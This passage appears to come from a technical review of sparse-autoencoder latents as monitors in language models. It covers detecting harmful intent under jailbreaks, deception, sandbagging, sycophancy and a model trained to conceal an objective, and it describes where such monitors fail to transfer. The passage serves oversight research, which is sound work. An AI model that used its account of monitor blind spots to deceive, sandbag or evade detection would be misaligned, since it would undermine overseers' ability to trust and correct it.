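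Those cosines are hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages for two kinds of prompt formed an equilateral triangle with the benign average, the directions from the benign average to the other two would have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of prompt had nothing else in common.

Adding the direction for any one of the 11 categories to Gemma's activations made the model refuse at least 92 percent of the test prompts, harmful or benign. Removing a single category's direction stopped at most 14 percent of refusals of harmful prompts, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81 percent. So the categories share a component that none of their individual directions captures well.

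Joad and colleagues also looked for refusal latents in published SAEs, ranking latents by how much more often they fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small core of latents recurred across categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Some of these less common latents were associated with a style of refusal, such as a terse "I don't understand", and some with a subject, such as legal disclaimers. A monitor that used only one of them would miss most refusals. But confusion and legal caution are plausibly different features, and no continuous variable connects them, so this looks more like several related features than like tiling.

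A model can also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak (text that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) could suppress the refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

To build a severity alarm, we would need to know where mildly and extremely harmful requests lie relative to each other in activation space. The available measurements only cover related questions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures the cosine between a prompt's activation and a learned harm direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful prompts, the cosine stays near zero until about layer 8, rises steadily through the middle layers and ends above roughly 0.4. This increase across layers doesn't tell us whether the cosine is higher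 for more harmful requests.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) varies the severity of harm. It places harms on one scale based on models' choices between pairs of them, with reference points ranging from a ten-minute wait for an online service to the deaths of one hundred people. But these choices don't show how a model represents severity internally, because it could order harms consistently whether its activations formed a line, a curve or separate clusters.

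The geometry may also depend on the layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the direction separating self-harm posts from other posts differs substantially between early and late layers. Most of the evidence for deception is indirect and comes from detectors that fail when the kind of lie changes.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected that a detector built on a few meaningful latents would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, so it would work better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe on the raw activations.

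They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT and 4,046 training examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous prompts, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests had one of four jailbreaks attached. To make the harmless examples harder to classify, they also put harmful-looking text into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, one of which was to repeat a text in capitals.

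The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training set and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

We would expect this if the dictionary had split harmful intent into fragments, but also if "harmful intent" is a human category that covers many separate features, such as violence, fraud and drug-making. In the second case, even a perfect dictionary would need many latents.

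Smith and colleagues also tested whether information lost in the SAE's reconstruction contributes, by training linear probes on the reconstructed activations. This lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test data. On the unfamiliar test, it lowered the AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the SAE further trained on chat data. With the original SAE, the share of pairs in which the probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one rises from about 0.1 percent to about 5 percent.

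Fragmentation alone doesn't explain that fall. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the reconstruction a score of

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $v_i$ its decoder direction. Every active latent contributes, so the probe can put the fragments back together. Either the SAE lost or distorted information that matters for unfamiliar prompts, or training on the reconstruction produced a probe that transfers less well.

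Smith and colleagues consider four explanations for the weakness of the sparse probes. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. The SAE may learn those concepts imperfectly, or may have no latent for some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, in which case a sparse probe would not favour the signal. They guess that several of these apply. Fragmentation would be one way of learning a concept imperfectly, but the test doesn't distinguish it from the other explanations.

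### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, because any single task might happen to suit linear probes. The tasks included predicting whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

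The study tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. For each task, the researchers chose the best of five ordinary methods by validation score and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

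SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement under harder conditions. This held at every setting tested, from 2 to 1,024 training examples and from 5 to 95 percent positive examples. When up to half of the training examples had the wrong label, a 128-latent SAE probe had no average advantage over logistic regression, the standard linear probe. Logistic regression also did better overall on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language.

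In one of those eight tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a latent missed part of the concept. The latent was labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms and had an AUC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and it was weaker in every other language they tried than in English.

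The label was accurate for English, so an overseer who tested it only on English text would have had no warning of the misses. But language isn't a continuous variable. This may still be a case of splitting, if the dictionary has another latent for living rooms in French, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does. An alarm on the English latent would have the same misses either way.

The researchers also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the poor transfer. A language model ranked each probe's eight latents by how relevant their labels were, and the researchers removed the least relevant. Cutting the probe to one latent improved the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC caused by changing the test data. A third task seemed to require all eight latents.

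They found little sign that better dictionaries help. Across eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The newest, Matryoshka, resists absorption better than the others, so we would expect a clearer improvement if absorption caused most of the gap. However, the comparison covers only one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

In an earlier test at Anthropic, SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. That test used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then trained ordinary probes to learn which tokens across the whole prompt to weight most, and the share fell to 8.7 percent. Much of the SAE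 probes' apparent advantage had come from comparing probes that used the whole prompt with probes that used only the last token.

The results for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are harder to use because *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of figures that rank the probes differently. In one set, a probe on raw activations reaches 100 percent accuracy and a probe on SAE latents reaches 93 to 100 percent. In the other, accuracy is about 60 percent for raw activations and 80 percent for SAE latents.

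### Lies of different kinds

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes to detect deception using 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. For Gemma-2-27B, they compared probes on layer 31 activations with probes on the 131,072 latents of a published SAE.

The table gives AUCs for logistic regression and then for a reference probe trained on half of each test set. The reference probe used activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. Its AUCs estimate how much information is available when the training data match the test data.

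| What the model lies about | Activations | SAE latents | Reference, activations | Reference, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

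The SAE latents did about as well as the activations or slightly worse. The larger problem is that most of the transferred probes were near or below chance (an AUC of 0.5). A probe with an AUC of 0.35 usually scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A fall from 0.35 to 0.31 means that it makes this mistake more often, which isn't clear evidence that the SAE lost information.

Moustafa and colleagues describe the last two rows, where the model lies in a harmful context, as an exception in which SAE features improved some scores. On the multiple-choice questions, two of the probe types gained only 0.01 in AUC. On hazardous knowledge, every probe type had a lower AUC with SAE features. One of them, which also uses products of pairs of inputs, caught 36 percent of the lies at a fixed threshold, up from 20 percent, but its AUC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so its scores had probably risen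 for honest answers too. The study includes no significance tests.

This design can't show how much fragmentation harms detection, because the probes took every latent as input and could still use information about a lie that was spread over 50 latents. The similar reference scores suggest that the SAE kept most of the information, and that the probes learned a pattern from the training examples that doesn't hold for other lies.

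Probes that don't use a dictionary have the same difficulty. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained linear probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These probes reached an AUC of 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). Probes trained directly on those two tests, using only the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data, reached 0.94 and 0.87.

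The role-play data therefore contained directions that could separate the other lies, but the first probes relied mostly on others. When Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from each test to choose the directions, about 15 were enough for a probe trained on role-play to come close to one trained on the test itself. So even if a dictionary didn't split deception across several features, an overseer could still train a detector on the wrong examples. The success of linear probes at detecting harmful intent doesn't carry over to deception.

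### Do sparse probes test the dictionary?

When Smith and colleagues published their results, they announced that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to drawing that conclusion from the results. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into concepts that people can understand, he argued, a sparse probe on those concepts might not transfer better than an ordinary probe. He therefore read the results as showing a limit of interpretability in general.

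A researcher on the DeepMind side replied that SAEs need a practical justification, and that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. The researcher would have accepted a slightly worse result, but thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAE was poor. The researcher also said this experiment was only one reason for the change of priorities, along with failures on other tasks and known defects such as absorption, missing features and low sensitivity.

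Marks accepted that such defects count against SAEs specifically. He proposed a different test, in which a person reads the latents' labels and decides which latents a classifier may use. This could help when an overseer knows that a classifier relies on something irrelevant but has no labelled data to separate it from the real signal. The DeepMind team asked whether this situation would arise often, since the same effort could go into collecting the data.

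Marks is right that a sparse probe's failure doesn't prove the dictionary is bad, because a sparse probe can fail even on a perfect dictionary if the target combines many features. But the DeepMind reply is more relevant to someone who wants an alarm for harmful intent today, because the linear probe worked and the sparse probes did worse. Neither argument depends on whether the dictionary fragments continuous variables.

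### How much of the gap is fragmentation?

None of these studies isolates the effect of fragmentation on an alarm. To do so, researchers could build four detectors for the same property and compare their AUCs: $A_{\text{raw}}$ for a linear probe on the activations, $A_{\text{rec}}$ for one on the reconstruction, $A_{\text{group}}$ for one on all the latents that respond to the property, and $A_{\text{one}}$ for the best single latent. The total gap then divides into three parts:

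$$A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\text{one}} = (A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\text{rec}}) + (A_{\text{rec}} - A_{\text{group}}) + (A_{\text{group}} - A_{\text{one}})$$

The first part reflects information the SAE loses. The second reflects anything outside the chosen group of latents, including latents the search missed. Only the third measures what is lost by relying on one latent when the information is spread across several. Smith and colleagues give numbers for the first part, 0.048 and 0.039 on unfamiliar prompts, and show plots for detectors with few latents.

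Even the third part would include the effects of causes other than tiling. A single latent could fall short because it covers only one stretch of a severity scale (tiling), because a more specific latent has absorbed some of its cases, or because the property consists of several unrelated features. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary severity and subject one at a time. If different latents activated at different severities with the subject fixed, that would indicate tiling.

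Misleading descriptions of latents are a separate problem. They can't lower the probes' scores in these comparisons, because the probes choose latents using labelled examples of the property. But they can mislead an overseer who searches the descriptions for "deception". In the Secret Agenda game, latents with such descriptions stayed inactive when models lied.

### Using latents to investigate

Finding an unexpected behaviour is easier than reliably detecting a known one. Suppose a latent fires in only a tenth of the cases in which a model hides something. An investigator who reads 50 such cases has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing it fire at least once, which may be enough to suggest that the model is hiding something. An alarm triggered by the same latent would miss 90 percent of cases.

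SAEs have helped researchers find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected such differences before comparing the methods, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe too.

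Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers took a vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences, and the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier that used only this latent was more accurate than logistic regression, although the researchers had trained both on the original, faulty labels. But they also found many of the errors by checking where logistic regression's predictions differed from the labels.

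*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) used latents to look for the causes of bad behaviour. The first model the researchers studied had been trained to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. They took prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to good ones, and asked which latents made the bad answers more likely.

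Removing each of about two million latents in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effects. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the answer's loss, which is low when the model finds the answer likely. The attribution for a latent with decoder direction $v_i$ is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot v_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot v_i\big)$$

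A latent's score is large when the activation lies further along $v_i$ than usual and moving in that direction makes the answer more likely. The researchers averaged this score over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good answer's average from the bad answer's, and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences.

The formula uses only the decoder direction and the original activation, so a latent can score highly on a token where it is inactive. This makes the search less vulnerable to gaps from absorption. But fragments with similar directions will get similar scores, so one feature could take up several of the 100 places.

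Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered models with each of the 100 latents and had GPT-5 grade the answers. The older method, which compares average activations in a misaligned model and an aligned one, found fewer latents that changed the behaviour. They repeated the process on a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both cases and also had the strongest steering effect, raising misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent.

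The texts that activated this latent most were political arguments, and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory answers. Few people would have searched for "provocative" content to explain why a model flatters its users, so the dictionary led to a new hypothesis, which the steering supported. Using the latent as an alarm would also require knowing how often it activates before a bad answer and how often it activates on harmless political writing, which the experiment doesn't measure.

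A small independent analysis looked for signs of concealment in a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hide an objective. It used 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. 43 latents were significantly more active on the concealing answers after correction for the number tested. One of the published examples does not meet the stated cutoff, so the exact count is doubtful.

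The latents may reflect the style of the answers. One responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question. The praise latent also distinguished the two kinds of answer in the original Llama model, which had no deceptive training, though about half as strongly. Both kinds of answer came from a dataset, so the model was processing examples of concealment and not necessarily concealing anything itself. The 43 latents could be fragments of one feature, or they could respond to 43 different habits of phrasing. We also can't tell from significant differences in their averages how many concealing answers any of them would detect.

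A detector that works doesn't reliably show what causes the behaviour either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by how closely their directions matched a linear probe for truth. It also ranked them by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

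Removing 16 latents that were on both lists changed 13 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones. Most of the changes were from "True" to "False", whatever the correct answer was, so they didn't make the model more honest. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test whether the latents on the two lists were fragments of the same features.

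AI developers now use these methods when they assess new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include evaluations based on a model's inner workings. In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with using SAE features and other interpretability methods to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability* (2026), a set of notes on the card, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers and used gradients to identify the features that affected the model's behaviour. The labels of these features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used features for chosen concepts, including deception and reward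 hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), to filter transcripts sampled during training.

Some false alarms are acceptable in this kind of filtering, because someone can read the selected transcripts and discard the harmless ones. But this review misses any harmful transcript that no feature selects. To estimate how many there are, auditors would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the filter did not select.

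## Can the fragments be regrouped after training?

An overseer with labelled examples can train a probe to find which latents to combine. Without labels, the overseer has to look for groups of latents in the dictionary, using either their decoder directions or their firing patterns.

### Clustering by decoder direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions. They reasoned that a sparsity penalty would spread a ring over many latents. Neighbouring latents would point in similar directions, so linking similar ones would connect the whole ring.

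In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours, dropped any link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters, reconstructing activations from one cluster's latents at a time and plotting the result. They found the rings of weekdays and months, but no other clear example. In GPT-2 small, a related method also found the years of the twentieth century. They couldn't tell whether their clustering had missed other multidimensional features or the models had few of them.

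The reasoning holds for a finely tiled ring. If the latents are evenly spaced, the cosine between neighbours is 0.87 with twelve latents and 0.62 with seven, so a cutoff of 0.5 links the whole ring, even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. But the cosine is only 0.31 with five latents and zero with four, so the method misses a compact dictionary entirely. It can also miss a tiled one if each direction includes a component specific to its tile, such as the word "Monday". If that component makes up half of each direction's squared length, the cosine between neighbours in the ring of twelve falls to 0.43.

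The informal post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes a clustering algorithm that sets aside latents without enough close neighbours. The algorithm set aside more than 90 percent of latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. The clusters it found were often easy to interpret. One in GPT-2 small had 17 latents for compass directions, and another had eight for weekdays and "yesterday". A third cluster had 11 latents that fired on recipes. Its label was more informative than those of some of its latents, which mentioned only punctuation or numbers, but cooking is a topic rather than a variable whose value could be read.

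This kind of search can also start from one known latent. *Llama Scope* took a latent for historical events that harmed humanity and looked up the most similar directions in three dictionaries. All 36 results concerned events such as wars, pandemics and natural disasters. The paper cautions that cosine similarity doesn't directly measure similarity of meaning.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for sets of directions that share a low-dimensional subspace. This avoids the problem with compact dictionaries, because perpendicular directions can lie in the same plane. But two latents that share a subspace may respond to different variables, so it is still worth checking when they fire.

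### Latents that fire together

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, counted how often pairs of latents fired within the same 256 tokens in Gemma-2-2B. When they divided the latents into two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose latents split into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. Two latents can evidently fire in the same passage because both are common in that kind of document, even if they represent different variables. Counting only pairs that fire on the same token should reduce this problem, but a single token can also carry several features that tend to occur together.

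Clarke (2024), in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, found groups of latents that fired together and jointly mapped the days of the week or the position within a web address. Such groups were rarer in larger dictionaries, probably because of feature splitting. Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports that in GPT-2 small the groups also became smaller as dictionaries grew. We would expect both changes if larger dictionaries fragment variables more, because a search for co-firing can't connect separate latents for Monday and Tuesday if they never fire together.

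### The Ising model, step by step

Bhalla and colleagues use a method that also counts it as evidence of a connection when two latents tend not to activate together. The method uses the Ising model from physics, which describes magnets whose neighbouring parts tend to point in the same direction or in opposite directions.

They begin by discarding the latents' strengths. For each activation, $s_i$ is +1 if latent $i$ is on and −1 if it is off. They then fit a probability to each pattern of on and off latents:

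$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ captures how readily latent $i$ fires in general, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between latents $i$ and $j$ (positive for attraction, negative for avoidance). If we know the state of every other latent, the log-odds that latent $i$ is on are

$$2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

Bhalla and colleagues choose the values that best predict each latent from all the others, because fitting the probabilities directly would mean summing over every possible pattern.

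The couplings leave out indirect connections that run through other latents. For example, a latent for legal terms and one for a formal tone may fire together only because both fire with a latent for contracts. Once the model accounts for the contracts latent, the coupling between the other two can be zero. A latent that fires on nearly everything gets a large $h_i$ but weak couplings.

Next, an algorithm searches for communities of latents that are strongly coupled to each other and weakly coupled to the rest. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues apply PCA to the latent values in each community. If a few dimensions explain most of the variation, the community may represent a manifold.

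### Why both signs count

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 tokens mention a temperature, with 100 each for freezing, cool, warm and hot. For two latents on their own, the coupling is

$$J = \frac14 \ln \frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{only first}}\; n_{\text{only second}}}$$

where each $n$ is a number of tokens. The table adds a few stray firings to keep the couplings finite.

| Arrangement | Ranges of the two latents | Both on | Exactly one on | Neither on | Coupling |
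|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | All temperatures; all temperatures | 390 | 20 | 590 | +1.94 |
| Shattering | Freezing; cool | 2 | 196 | 802 | −0.45 |
| Dilution | Freezing and cool; cool and warm | 100 | 200 | 700 | +0.49 |
| Dilution | Freezing and cool; warm and hot | 2 | 396 | 602 | −0.87 |

The shattered latents fire together on only two tokens, whereas they would do so on ten if they were independent. A search that kept only positive couplings would leave all four shattered latents ungrouped. Bhalla and colleagues therefore search for communities using $|J|$, so that a negative coupling counts as much as a positive one of the same size as evidence of a connection.

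They then use the signs and the group's size to tell the arrangements apart. This works less well for a ring captured by four latents pointing right, left, up and down. Opposite latents never fire together, so the couplings are mixed, as in dilution.

Avoidance between rare latents is also hard to detect. Two unrelated latents that each fire on one token in 1,000 would fire together about once in a million tokens. An overseer would need to see about three million tokens without a joint firing to be 95 percent confident that the two avoid each other. If each fires on one token in 10,000, that rises to 300 million. Latents for dangerous behaviour may well be this rare, so an overseer should collect text in which the behaviour is common rather than rely on a general sample.

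### Five measures on nine latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to measure whether two latents belong together. They took three variables in Llama-3.1-8B (colours, days and temperature) and used labelled data to choose the top three latents for each. A good measure should give high scores to the nine pairs of latents from the same variable and low scores to the 27 pairs from different variables.

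| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | The directions of two latents | Didn't recover the groups |
| Pearson correlation | The strengths of their activations | Didn't recover the groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | How often they fire together, relative to chance | Less clear than the best two |
| Conditional co-activation | How likely one is to fire when the other does | Among the clearest two |
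| Ising coupling | Their connection after accounting for other latents | Among the clearest two |

This is a small test, and Bhalla and colleagues judged it from heat maps. It also puts decoder similarity at a disadvantage, because three latents spaced evenly around a ring have a cosine of −0.5 with one another, and the test leaves out any latents between them that could link them in a chain. Engels and colleagues did recover weekdays from decoder directions when they used the whole dictionary.

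Conditional co-activation was also among the best measures and is much simpler to calculate than the Ising couplings, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the Ising model. The better argument for the Ising model is that it can connect latents that tend not to activate together, but the comparison doesn't examine shattered latents separately.

### Groups found in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then ran the Ising method on a BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate communities. The researchers had already studied these variables, so they could recognise the results.

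The same search produced the community for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which the researchers hadn't looked for. This is the most promising result for safety work, because an overseer would like to discover dangerous variables that nobody has named. But we can't tell from these successes how many known variables the method misses or how many communities are meaningless.

Regrouping will probably miss many manifolds. On the synthetic manifolds, the groups were cleanest at intermediate budgets and broke up when the latents became diluted. Bhalla and colleagues say that diluted latents don't form well-defined communities, and they observed dilution in Llama. They call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire is working on architectures designed to find manifolds. An alternative is to train a dictionary with groups of directions from the start, an approach that *Guided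 Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) builds on.

A group can also have a clear statistical structure without doing the job it seems to do. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) applied the Ising method to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Xu then compared the damage from removing each group with the damage from removing random heads. In two models with about a billion parameters each, the groups passed this test, though one passed only weakly. In the clearest case, removing ten heads from OLMo 1B reduced its accuracy on ordinary text from 28 to 10 percent.

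The result was different in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Xu found a group of 22 heads whose statistical signal was well above chance, but removing the group improved the model's predictions. Heads aren't latents, so this doesn't give a failure rate for dictionary groups, but it shows why an overseer should test a group's effect on the model before treating it as part of a mechanism.

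### Reading a value from a group

Once an overseer has a group, its directions can provide more than an on/off signal. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main dimensions of the group's decoder directions, and let $x_0$ be the average activation on text where the variable is absent. The projection of a new activation $x$ is

$$y = Q^\top (x - x_0)$$

The length $\|y\|$ indicates whether the variable is present, and the position of $y$ indicates its value.

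The days of the week might form a ring in a plane, with Monday at 0 degrees and each following day 51.4 degrees further round. An activation that projects to $(1.2, 1.6)$ has length 2 and an angle of 53 degrees, so it probably represents Tuesday. A projection of $(0.12, 0.16)$ has the same angle but a tenth of the length, so the text may not mention a day.

An alarm for dangerous requests could use the same method, going off only when the projection is long and its position is beyond 6 on the severity scale. This would separate a severity of 2 from a severity of 9, which the maximum, sum and norm of the ten severity latents couldn't do. The overseer would still need labelled examples to learn which positions are dangerous.

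The choice of $x_0$ matters. Suppose temperatures lie along a line from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, and text without a temperature lies at $(0, 0)$. Every temperature has a length of at least 1 when $x_0$ is $(0, 0)$. But if $x_0$ is the average temperature, $(1, 0)$, a mild day has a length of zero and looks like text with no temperature.

The subspace should also have only as many dimensions as needed to represent the variable. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, if an unrelated activation points in a random direction, about 2.7 percent of its length lies in a three-dimensional subspace, but 11 percent lies in a 50-dimensional one. A large group can therefore pick up a lot of unrelated activity unless the overseer keeps only its main dimensions.

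### Which steps have been tested?

Bhalla and colleagues tested the projection on days and colours, using the top three latents for each. It reproduced the original shape more faithfully than either a reconstruction from those latents alone or a plot of their raw values. This is probably because the projection uses the latents' directions but not their activations, so it still works at points where the right latent is inactive. Two latents with non-parallel directions are enough to define a ring's plane, even if the dictionary has no latent for Thursday.

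Engels and colleagues tested whether a plane from a decoder cluster carries information that Mistral 7B uses. They gave the model questions such as "Two days from Monday is", fitted a circle to the weekdays in that plane at layer 8, and moved the activation to another day's position. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average. On average, the answer for the new day scored 2.01 higher than the original answer, compared with 2.58 when they fitted a plane directly to labelled prompts.

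The plane from the cluster worked better when reused at layer 6 than the plane fitted to layer 8 prompts. The new answer led by 2.32 with the cluster's plane, but the two answers were almost tied with the fitted plane. This is good evidence that a cluster can identify a useful subspace, though only for weekdays in one model.

Some evidence also supports reading presence from length and value from position. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues plotted, the main direction of variation was a kind of intensity, which appeared as the ring's radius. When they moved Mistral's activation to different points inside and outside the weekday circle, its answer depended on the angle. They also found that "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, so positions between the days were meaningful too.

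Levinson's study comes closest to a test on ordinary text. Levinson selected 13 groups of latents from a Gemma-2-9B dictionary whose combined output seemed to form a triangle or a tetrahedron. A model could use such a shape to represent a mixture of three or four possibilities, with one at each corner. Levinson then checked whether an activation's position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the group's best single latent did.

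Position predicted better in at least one of two tests for five of the 13 groups, and for none of three groups assembled at random. For the other eight of the 13, an overseer would have gained nothing on this measure by reading the position. Levinson treats an advantage for position as evidence against tiling, but a position calculated from several tiles could also predict better than any one tile.

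Changing the position gave less convincing results. Levinson steered the model towards different corners and had another model judge whether the text matched the intended corner. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most of the real groups scored in the same range. The highest score, 0.42, came from a group of six latents related to grammatical person, which had also passed one of the prediction tests.

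None of these studies measures how often a threshold on the length of a projection gives false alarms, or estimates the severity of a dangerous request. An overseer would have to test both the threshold and the severity estimate before using a group as an alarm.

### Where regrouping fails

Some latents serve more than one feature. Bhalla and colleagues warn that these latents distort the firing statistics, and that a method that assigns each latent to one community can't place them correctly. They also distort the projection. Suppose a latent's direction has a component of 0.8 in the temperature subspace and 0.6 along a direction for unfriendliness. Adding that latent to the temperature group may add unfriendliness to the subspace, so a hostile message could be mistaken for one about the weather.

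Firing patterns may not reveal that a group of latents mixes several concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that each latent corresponded to at most one concept when judged by its activations, but steering a single latent generally affected many. An overseer can check for mixing by changing one property of a text at a time and seeing whether the group's projection responds to properties it isn't supposed to track.

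Topics that occur together are harder to rule out as the cause of a group, because the Ising model can account for a topic only if the dictionary has latents that track it. If requests about explosives and requests about poisons often appear in the same test set, their latents may form one group even though no continuous variable connects them. The overseer can test for this with texts that contain one subject but not the other.

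Regrouping also can't recover a variable whose directions are missing from the dictionary. Rare variables could be missing if tiling takes up too many latents, as Michaud and colleagues fear. A linear probe on the original activations might still detect a missing variable if the overseer has examples of it.

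## Can a dictionary be trained to keep a variable whole?

Regrouping can only use the latents that training produced, so changing the training might be a better remedy. Some methods keep one direction per latent and discourage splitting and absorption. Others give each unit a small block of directions, so that it can hold a whole ring or curve.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption increases the training loss of a Matryoshka SAE, because each of its nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation alone. In the earlier example, "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent for S. If that latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary misses only the direction for "short", and its squared error is 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the S direction and the general latent doesn't fire, the full dictionary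 still reconstructs the activation, but the smallest one misses both directions and its squared error rises to 2.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active. Absorption scores over five training runs averaged 0.19 for BatchTopK and 0.04 for Matryoshka. The advantage isn't universal. When Dalili and Mahdavi compared ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had the lowest rate of full first-letter absorption. Martin-Linares and Ling add that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and change between training runs.

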